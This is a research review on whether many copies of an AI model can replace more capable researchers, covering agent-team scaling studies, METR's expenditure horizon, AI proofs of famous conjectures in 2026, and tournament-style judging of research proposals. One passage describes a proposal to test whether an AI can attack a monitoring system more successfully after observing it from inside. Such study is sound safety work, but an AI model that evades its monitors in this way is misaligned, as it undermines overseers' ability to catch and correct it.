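Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this evidence was weaker than it looked. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but nobody had measured how similar human answers would be.

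Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses, and many other metaphors appeared less often. At that rate, 10,000 responses would include nearly 2,000 without a river. Many of the rarer metaphors came from five models that tended to list several at once, so copies of a single model might vary less. Changing the prompt reliably made the responses more varied. A laboratory can therefore get unusual ideas from its copies, but it should ask for them instead of relying on chance.

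### Whether variety can beat ability

Trammell, who compared a hundred Einsteins with an Einstein and a Bohr, calls the current sameness of AI copies "a severe limitation". He thinks it would remain one even if every copy of Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, were as clever as Einstein. But he expects AI teams to become more varied than human ones, because artificial neural networks are much easier to change than brains. Developers could train copies in different directions, or let each keep learning from its own work.

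The best-known mathematical argument for diversity is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, each problem solver starts from some solution and improves it until they get stuck, and then another solver takes over. Hong and Page assume that no solver always reaches the best solution, that for any other solution there is a solver who can improve it, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. They prove that a large enough group of randomly chosen solvers can outperform an equally large group of the best solvers.

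To see why, suppose there are four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each is equally likely to be the starting point.

- Ann can improve a 1 to a 3 and a 2 to a 4, but she gets stuck at 3. Her average result is 3.5.
- Ben can do nothing with a 1 or a 2, but he can improve a 3 to a 4. His average result is 2.75.

Ann is the better solver, but any number of copies of Ann still average 3.5, because they all get stuck at 3. Ann and Ben together always reach 4.

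The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is nearly trivial because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Hong and Page choose their best solvers from a pool that may contain many copies of each type. If the pool is large enough, copies of the single best solver fill every place in the group. A large enough random group, by contrast, contains every type of solver. Some solver can improve any solution except the best, so the random group cannot get stuck. Thompson also argued that random selection, not diversity, explained the success of the diverse groups in Hong and Page's computer simulations. The philosopher Daniel Singer later defended diversity as the explanation.

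The theorem's comparison with copies of one person is odd for people, because a university that hires the ten best mathematicians gets ten different people. But a laboratory that copies its best AI does get identical researchers, so Thompson's criticism does little to weaken the theorem as a warning about copies. However, the theorem also assumes that, for every solution except the best, someone in the population can improve it. If no good researcher can improve the current solution, a diverse group of them gets stuck too.

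Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that people who hope for groundbreaking work from AI should stop concentrating on individual models. Experiments with mixed teams of models modestly support this view so far. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team of five small models from different families made better estimates than any of its members. On questions with a single right answer, mixed teams outperformed their average member but not their strongest one.

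*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small trial to predict whether a larger team will help. The method estimates how many members contribute independent evidence and whether that number keeps growing with the team. Fortuna and Bertalanič report that, across the 44 conditions tested, only teams that mixed different models avoided a hard ceiling. A laboratory might therefore gain more from training ten different models than from running ten times as many copies of one.

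### Why two agents are not two people

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares improving a program to picking apples from a tree. A person can reach any apple, but an agent (an AI system that works by itself) can reach only the low ones. The agent works quickly and cheaply until it has picked nearly everything within its reach.

Let *h* be the share of apples that agents can reach, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ the money spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ the rates at which they find apples. The share of apples still on the tree is

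*h* e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *h*) e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

The first term represents the low apples, which both people and agents pick. The second represents the high apples, which only people pick, so it does not include spending on agents.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and agents can reach 40 of them. In a week of work, a person picks 20 percent of the apples left on the whole tree. For what that week of work costs, an agent picks half of the apples left within its reach.

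| Weeks of work bought | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 | 49 | 35 |
| 10 | 89 | just under 40 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 40 |

In this example, one agent does as much as one person, but two agents do less than two people, and a thousand agents do less than three. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever agents are faster than people and have a limited reach.

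The model also explains why an agent's measured ability depends on who has already worked on the program. An agent finds many low apples that people overlooked if only people have worked on it. If other agents have already worked on it, a new agent finds few apples, while a person still picks the usual 20 percent of what remains. The laboratory should therefore spend on agents first and switch to people once another dollar spent on agents achieves no more than a dollar spent on people.

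If *N* copies make progress *N*^λ times as fast, enough copies can match any finite advantage in quality. In the apple-picking model, however, only a more capable agent can reach higher apples, no matter how many copies are picking. Running the copies faster doesn't extend their reach either, since an agent's extra hours count the same as extra agents. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect progress to jump when a new generation of agents arrives, then slow as those agents run out of apples they can reach.

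An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy provides some evidence for this pattern. He let an agent try about 700 changes to a program that trains a small language model. In two days it found about 20 that worked together and cut the time needed to match an older model, GPT-2, by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a similar model as quickly as possible, shows the difference in depth between human and AI contributions more clearly. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the training time by 21 percent and has since been used to train much larger models. Two contributions from AI systems used standard programming techniques and saved about 1 percent each.

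Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of what an agent could add to a well-studied program in March 2026, one of about a week of professional work and the other of about a month. Newer agents should reach higher, but it matters more whether a given agent's reach is fixed. The apple-picking model assumes that picking one apple never brings another within reach, but in research an easy result can be a step towards a harder one. If copies can build on each other's results, many of them could get further than any one could alone.

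### Agents and people on the same budget

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with 61 human experts on the same seven machine-learning tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total across several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time.

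Those agents are long out of date. In July 2026, METR applied the same idea to newer agents with a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and people would make equal progress. The agent is the better use of money only below that budget. Unlike a simple comparison of hours, the measure can include the cost of computing.

METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun. It first estimated that each 1 percent improvement had cost about $2,500 in human labour. For this estimate, two leading contributors recalled how long they had spent on six improvements, and an AI judge estimated the effort behind the others. METR then let agents spend up to $10,000 each over five days, with 32 advanced chips for their experiments. The agents started from a program that took about 86 seconds to train the model.

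Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. The most successful, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made training about 4 percent faster.

The agents mostly adjusted existing settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, largely by combining a few settings in different ways. The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the best models' ideas, and particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. But he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

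The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR acknowledges several other limits. Computing made up 70 to 90 percent of most of the agents' budgets, but the human estimate left it out. METR thinks its agents ran experiments inefficiently, although it doubts that a better setup would have raised the final speedup much. AI had already made some improvements to the starting program, which may have left fewer easy ones to find. The models' developers might also have trained them on this competition, which would make them look better than they are. The test covers only agents working alone on one problem, so people with AI assistance could do much better.

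For the laboratory, the exact dollar amounts matter less than the pace of the agents' progress, which usually came early and then slowed sharply, as the apple-picking model predicts. However, each run used a single agent, and a longer run is not necessarily equivalent to more runs.

### One long run or many short ones

Whether a fixed amount of computing achieves more in one long run or in several short ones depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. The ten runs counted as a success if any one of them solved the task.

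| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Tasks in a computer terminal (TerminalBench) | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Splitting the budget among several runs helped most with questions the models could answer without tools. On the other tasks, each run needed a lot of computing before it made progress. In software engineering, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget exceeded about 23 million tokens.

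Newer models benefited less from the split on all five benchmarks. On the advanced mathematics problems, three of the six models did better with one long run, though there were only 12 problems. If this trend continues, making copies faster will become more valuable relative to making more of them, because a fast copy can finish a long run in the time a slow one needs for a short run.

A run that is too short may achieve nothing. *SEAR* (2026) had AI agents develop control programs for robots in either one 60-minute session or three separate 20-minute attempts. The long session was better when the model usually needed more than 20 minutes for its first success. One model, Kimi K3, submitted a program in 68 percent of its two-hour runs but only 10 percent of its 40-minute attempts. In the repeated-tries formula, shortening the runs can reduce *p* so much that the extra tries do not make up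 for it.

But longer runs stop helping too. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, let agents improve programs for hours and found that the agents' changes got smaller and smaller. In one set of runs, 532 of 763 turns produced no new program, almost always because the agent said it could not improve further. One agent said it had reached the practical limit when its program took 1,710 steps of computation. It later got down to 1,644, and a team using the same model reached 1,077.

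Tan and colleagues overcame this by deleting the agents' notes and history and restarting them with only the best program so far. On a programming contest problem, a single agent that kept its history improved its score by a further 1.6 percent, while one that restarted improved by 4.5 percent at about half the cost. A team of four gained 9.2 percent from restarting and 1.4 percent from continuing.

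This casts doubt on the idea that a fast copy would use 30 years of thinking as well as a person would. Given more time, the agents in this experiment kept returning to the same approach, and forgetting made them more productive. People also get stuck, but they take breaks, change projects and talk to colleagues from other fields. A laboratory may have to arrange something similar for its copies.

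### Teams of agents

Copies can also work together. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. In it, 100 copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, including faster chip code, formal mathematics and the analysis of underground pollution. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. The copies worked separately or in teams of ten that shared an online forum, and on four tasks they also worked as a single team of 100.

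Adding more separate copies soon stopped helping much. Fifty copies achieved between 81 and 100 percent of the improvement that 100 did. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate copies on 10 of the 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks. On all four, it did worse than a team of 64, and the ten teams of ten beat it by 8 to 30 percent.

A simple statistical model explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* independent attempts has an expected score of about

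*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*)

Extra attempts soon add little to the best score, while raising the average score raises the best score by the same amount. On one task, a single copy scored 52 on average (standard deviation 12), and a team of ten scored 79 (standard deviation 8.5). The model predicts that the best of 100 copies working separately would score about 82, and the best of ten teams about 92. By the same calculation, matching the ten teams would take about 1,700 separate copies. A single team of 100 would benefit from cooperation but have only one attempt.

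The model correctly predicted whether teams or separate copies would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It is less accurate where many attempts fail completely or scores approach a maximum.

Wang and colleagues also compared many weaker agents with a few stronger ones at equal cost. A team of ten small models costs about as much as one or two agents that use GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, teams of the small model won on four of eight tasks. In formal mathematics, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat a single team, but eight teams scored 52 and five GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 48. The stronger model had a higher average score, but its results varied little between runs, so extra runs did not help much. This is good evidence that many weaker copies can replace a better researcher on some tasks where a program can identify the best result.

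The teams did better because their members shared what they learned. They posted short reports on a forum about what had worked and what had failed, and often adopted a teammate's best solution within minutes. This copying may also be why the largest teams did poorly, since everyone soon worked on the same solution. But Wang and colleagues ran each of the largest team sizes only one to five times. The forum's index also showed members of those teams only new and unread posts, so some of the decline may come from the forum rather than from team size.

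Teams did worse when one copy managed the others, who reported to it and never heard from each other. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68, while the average team without a manager scored 77. The managed teams were held up because everyone had to wait for the manager's instructions. But *AReaL-RSI* (2026) used a leader and specialized roles while letting agents share their experience, and in all seven comparisons this produced faster programs than either independent work or sharing without roles.

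Other experiments also find that small teams can help:

- *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) had agents teach a simulated robot to make toast. Four agents working together scored 92 after 4.9 hours, and one agent with a larger budget scored 63 after 13.7 hours.
- In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of one model shared their findings while searching the web for answers. Each copy became more accurate as the team grew to about five members, with little further gain up to eight.

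Larger teams can also perform worse than smaller ones. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that teams of copies improved up to a certain size and then got worse as they repeated information and followed conflicting lines of reasoning. The number of tokens they used grew with the square of the team's size, so a team ten times as large needed about 100 times as many. According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gains on short, self-contained tests may not carry over to tasks that require agents to act over a long period. On those tasks, one agent's mistakes can spread to the others, while a single agent keeps everything it has learned in one place.

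The result most directly relevant to AI research is less encouraging. One of Tan and colleagues' four tasks was to improve the training of a small language model, much as Karpathy's agent had done. Four separate agents did no better on average than one agent with the same total budget. A team that shared its work and restarted periodically beat both, but by only about 2 percent.

### An experiment with more copies

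Trammell proposes putting growing groups of agents on one fixed problem, which could settle much of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues have already done a version of this with up to 100 copies, but the main theories' predictions differ most at larger numbers. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 would make progress four times as fast if λ is 0.3. If the copies work separately and their scores follow a bell curve, it would raise the best score by about 1.3 standard deviations. It would change nothing if the apple-picking model is right and the first 100 copies have already found everything within their reach.

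A curve fitted to small groups cannot show which prediction is right. *AIRA_2* (2026), for example, fits a formula for how an AI research system's performance depends on the number of agents and the time they have. In the formula, adding agents or time yields smaller and smaller gains, but performance is assumed to approach 100 percent as either grows without limit. This assumption rules out a permanent ceiling below 100 percent, regardless of the data.

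To test whether more copies can make up for lower ability, researchers would also have to give the same problem to a few copies of a stronger model. If the weaker model's score kept rising as copies were added and passed the stronger model's, the crossing point would show how many weaker copies match those few stronger ones. If it levelled off below the stronger model's score, the researchers could repeat the test with a group of weaker models trained in different ways. A higher score would suggest that the first group had been limited by how similar its copies were. If the varied group levelled off at the same score, a lack of ability would be the more likely explanation.

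The test would need several problems, because any one might have an unusually low or high ceiling. It would also need runs with a fixed total number of chips and runs with a fixed number per copy, to distinguish a shortage of ideas from a shortage of experiments. At METR's budget of $10,000 per agent, a group of 10,000 would cost $100 million, so the largest groups would have to work on something much cheaper than the NanoGPT speedrun.

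## AI mathematics, where a proof can be checked

Mathematics suits the use of many copies better than almost any other subject. If 10,000 copies try to prove a theorem and only one succeeds, a computer can pick out the correct proof, and the 9,999 failures do no harm. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, which the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These results support the case for copies only if the AI succeeded because of the number of attempts or the time spent on them, and not simply because it was better at mathematics than any person.

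### How a proof checker filters attempts

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs as code. A small program at its core, called the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however the author found it. A proof checker can therefore identify a correct proof that only a few copies find, which a vote among the copies would discard.

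A filter for thousands of attempts has to be much more reliable than a filter for one. If a checker wrongly accepted one bad proof in 1,000, then 10,000 bad attempts would produce about ten false successes. An AI could also redefine a term and prove an easy theorem under a famous name. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore applies four tests:

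- Experts have confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, accept the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Writing a proof in Lean can cost more than finding it. Binder (2026) estimates in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI companies spent an average of $110 on computing to solve a problem and $940 to formalize a solution in Lean. At those rates, a laboratory would pay $1.1 million for 10,000 attempts and another $9.4 million to formalize them all. It could save money by having copies criticize the attempts first, but they might reject a correct proof because it looked strange. Binder considers his estimates highly uncertain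 because the companies publish little about their costs and he had data on only nine solved problems.

### Hundreds of problems at three hours each

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026), so it got results on about 9 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent.

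Very little of this came from many copies working on the same problem. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI writes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that they say produced earlier results.

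The average result took between 2 and 40 days of work at Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. Binder estimates that a mathematician needs about four and a half months of full-time research per paper, and he considers even that optimistic for problems like these. The conversion is rough because the rate comes from AI research tasks. But it suggests that the model solved these problems with less work than a good mathematician would have needed, so the quantity of work cannot explain its success.

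Making many attempts did increase the total number of results, because the model could work on 4,000 problems where a person might manage a handful. It is less clear how much repeated attempts at the same problems would add. If every problem had the same 9 percent chance of yielding a result, ten attempts at each would produce results on about 62 percent of them. But if the model can solve only certain problems, ten attempts might hardly improve on one. OpenAI could find out by running the same model again on the roughly 3,600 problems where it failed.

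The release also showed the value of checking proofs. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs within four days. They also found that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew the three proofs because of a sign error and had not put any of them into Lean.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ multiplications to multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of *n* that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024 the best known method had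 an exponent of about 2.371.

OpenAI put the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4, or 2.25, in two AI-generated papers, which Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The first, on 2 October, proved that 9/4 is achievable. The second, published on 24 November, is a 111-page proof that no lower exponent is achievable. OpenAI also formalized the value of the exponent in Lean. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a trillion multiplications, and the new theorem implies that every method needs at least 500 million.

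The October proof took a theory of Strassen's own and applied it to polynomial multiplication. Within weeks, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had extended the result to every number system that allows division. Several people could therefore work with the idea once they had seen it, although nobody had found it in the decades since Strassen's discovery. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam also proved that arguments of this kind can never give an exponent below 9/4, so more copies trying to get below it in the same way would all have failed.

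The November proof works by contradiction. If some method had an exponent below 9/4, repeatedly applying it would compress a certain kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. The network would eventually be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such method exists. The proof combines familiar tools, such as networks that sort lists, with a new way of assigning each mathematical object in the argument a number that behaves like a distance.

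This result is evidence against the idea that an AI trained on experts' writing must share their expectations. An AI that shared them would have kept looking for methods with an exponent closer to 2. But if the prompt told the AI that found this result to look for a lower bound, it may have needed less independence than this suggests.

OpenAI's figures do not show how many agents or how much computing either proof took. They are averages over hundreds of problems, and OpenAI published them seven weeks before the November paper.

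### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis is that all of them, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread out regularly enough that the usual estimate of how many there are below a number *x* is wrong by at most roughly √*x*.

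One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker version, in which the error is at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, this limits the error to 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis would limit it to 10⁸. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who contributed what. The proof builds on an argument that Stepanov used on a version of the problem with curves over finite number systems in place of the whole numbers. Stepanov used polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this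 repetition, which is one reason his method had not carried over.

Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation for whole numbers. Claude then supplied what he considers the decisive step, which was to imitate the missing repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, a known technique for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude also suggested using about √*X* links for a sum over the primes up to *X*, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand.

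The key idea was therefore a new use of known techniques. Maier lists ingredients from many parts of number theory, and few people know all of them well. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November. Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) that he did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether he used closer to one copy or 10,000 copies over those six weeks, and the two would support very different conclusions.

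Most of the proof's original length was unnecessary, so length alone doesn't show that finding the proof took many copies. The original fills 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Alpöge said that the prose version was about 60,000 pages and that his earlier figure of over 250,000 was a joke, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, some Anthropic colleagues and Claude published a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks the next day. Producing the longer version may still have helped Claude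 find the argument.

### A team of agents and class groups

Google DeepMind's December 2026 result more openly involved a team of AI agents, which proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The conjecture concerns number systems in which numbers can break down into prime-like factors in more than one way. For example, when the square root of −5 is added to the whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorization fails in such a system, and Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible class group occurs.

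The use of a team does not show that the team was necessary. To test that, DeepMind would have to give one agent the same total computing and guidance. Pagano's contribution is equally hard to isolate, because an expert who steers agents away from hopeless approaches may save them thousands of attempts.

### Number of attempts or a better model

The clearest comparison would give an older model thousands of attempts at an unsolved problem and a newer model a few attempts at the same problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with teams of agents, many copies of a small model narrowly outscored a few copies of a much stronger one at formal mathematics, at equal cost. That supports the idea that many weaker copies can replace a few stronger ones where a computer can check the result, but the tasks were far easier than a famous conjecture. The comparisons available for the 2026 results are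 less direct.

The best evidence that quantity helped comes from the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI solved it in September, and its October announcement links the later results to the same internal model. Binder estimates that the solution took $2.7 million of computing, about 24,000 times as much as the average problem in his data. By the earlier conversion from tokens, this is very roughly a few hundred to a few thousand researcher-years. The laboratory with 10,000 fast copies could do that much work within a week.

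So the same model apparently needed far more work to solve one of the hardest problems than an ordinary one. This doesn't show how quickly the chance of success rises with effort, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a tenth of the budget would have been enough. It also doesn't show that a weaker model could have found the solution with a larger budget.

The evidence for a better model is that the solutions arrived suddenly. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in titles and abstracts, and counted how many had been solved.

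| Rank of problem | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Increase in the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

In October 2025, OpenAI announced solutions to ten much more obscure problems, then learned that people had already solved them. A year later, AI systems had solved dozens of the best-known problems, sometimes with human help. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year. That growth is too small to explain the change unless companies also moved a much larger share of their computing to mathematics, so better models are the more likely explanation.

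The kinds of problem AI solved support the same conclusion. Binder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the problems people solved in the previous decade. Many fast copies should be especially good at finding counterexamples, because they can try many candidates and need only one that works. Yet most of the AI results were general proofs, which depend more on finding the right idea.

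Published successes can mislead readers about how many attempts they took. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported that each solution had cost less than $2,000, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve at that price. The October release is better evidence because it includes the number of problems attempted.

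These comparisons suggest that the models of autumn 2026 had become better than good mathematicians. Proof checkers may have contributed to this, because they can also be used to reward correct proofs during training. The laboratory's copies are no better than good researchers, so most of the 2026 results are weak evidence for what the copies could do. The Navier–Stokes result comes closest to supporting the case for them, because the amount of work seems to have mattered there as well as the models' ability.

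### How much the mathematicians mattered

The October results show that AI can solve old problems without a genius directing it, if OpenAI's account of single prompts is right. The Riemann hypothesis is a less clear example, because Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI mathematics, who said that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

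Williams reports that on the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. Alpöge's part in both results suggests that his judgement mattered. But he also had access to Anthropic's internal models, which most mathematicians did not, so we can't tell from his record how much was due to his talent and how much to the models. Anthropic could test this by giving the same problem, without his directions, to the version of Claude he used, provided that version had not seen the proof.

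Mathematicians also disagree about how original the AI's ideas are. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 of OpenAI's October results with "clever new ideas" that people have yet to understand. Leech and colleagues see less originality in the proof of the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and cite a verdict of "nothing much". The paper with the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis.

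Both assessments could be right. Combining two methods that no expert had managed to combine resembles what Cunningham calls interpolation, where an AI draws on several people's knowledge to reach an answer that none of them had. This may require only thorough knowledge of many fields and enough patience to try the combinations, rather than a deep new concept. A large group of good specialists has that knowledge between them, but they would have to share it much better than people do. Copies that are only good might gain the most here.

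There is some evidence that AI did not solve only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky points to the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. In Binder's table, AI also solved problems of every rank at broadly similar rates.

A laboratory cannot use a proof checker to decide which problem deserves 10,000 copies. According to Mowshowitz, when someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. A laboratory relying on such estimates would have assigned its copies to other problems. In these cases people had already identified the important questions, some more than a century ago, and Alpöge had decided that the hardest was worth trying.

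## AI research and AI safety research, where ideas must be judged

Most research has nothing like a proof checker. If a laboratory's 10,000 copies each propose an experiment, no program can identify the best proposal, so a person or an AI has to judge them. The laboratory gains little from a brilliant proposal if the judge rejects it.

### Choosing one proposal from 1,024

Suppose the copies write 1,024 research proposals and the laboratory can carry out only one. A judge compares the proposals in pairs and keeps whichever seems better in each pair, leaving 512 after the first round and one after the tenth. The best proposal must win all ten of its comparisons, which happens with probability *p*¹⁰ if the judge is right with probability *p* each time.

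The best proposal wins the knockout about 7 percent of the time if the judge is right 77 percent of the time, and 0.6 percent of the time if the judge is right 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random would find it 0.1 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate in every comparison and that its mistakes in different rounds are independent. In practice, the best proposal would easily beat a much weaker one but might lose to a close rival. The calculation also counts any winner except the best proposal as a failure, even the second-best. That is too harsh if the top proposals are about equally good, but reasonable if one of them is worth more than all the rest.

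The laboratory can improve its chances by collecting several judgements of each pair and following the majority. If the judgements are independent, the best proposal wins this often:

| Judgements of each pair | Judge is right 77% of the time | Judge is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 24% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 42% | 2.2% |
| 15 | 90% | 9% |

The weaker judge would need about 130 independent judgements of each pair to reach 90 percent. The whole knockout would take roughly 133,000 judgements, or only 13 for each of the 10,000 copies. Many poor judges could therefore replace a good one if their errors were independent.

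Copies of one model share many of their errors, though. If a model firmly prefers the worse proposal in 40 percent of pairs, a majority vote among a million copies will still choose the worse proposal in those pairs.

Experiments can replace some of the judging. If the laboratory can test 64 proposals, it can stop the knockout after four rounds. The best proposal is still among the 64 about 35 percent of the time with the better judge and 13 percent with the weaker one, compared with 6 percent by chance. This works best where a small experiment can show which idea is good.

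### How well researchers and models judge proposals

The accuracies of 77 and 60 percent are estimates for human experts and the best AI model, respectively, in a test from August 2026. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured how often AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic, and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have led to them. The model then generated 135 new proposals from 45 such questions. One of the new proposals would test whether an AI can attack a monitoring system more successfully after observing it from the inside.

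Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with a partner. Before the discussions, other researchers shared a given researcher's preference 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, Baig and colleagues found 68 percent agreement when they counted only preferences that the researcher held with strong confidence.

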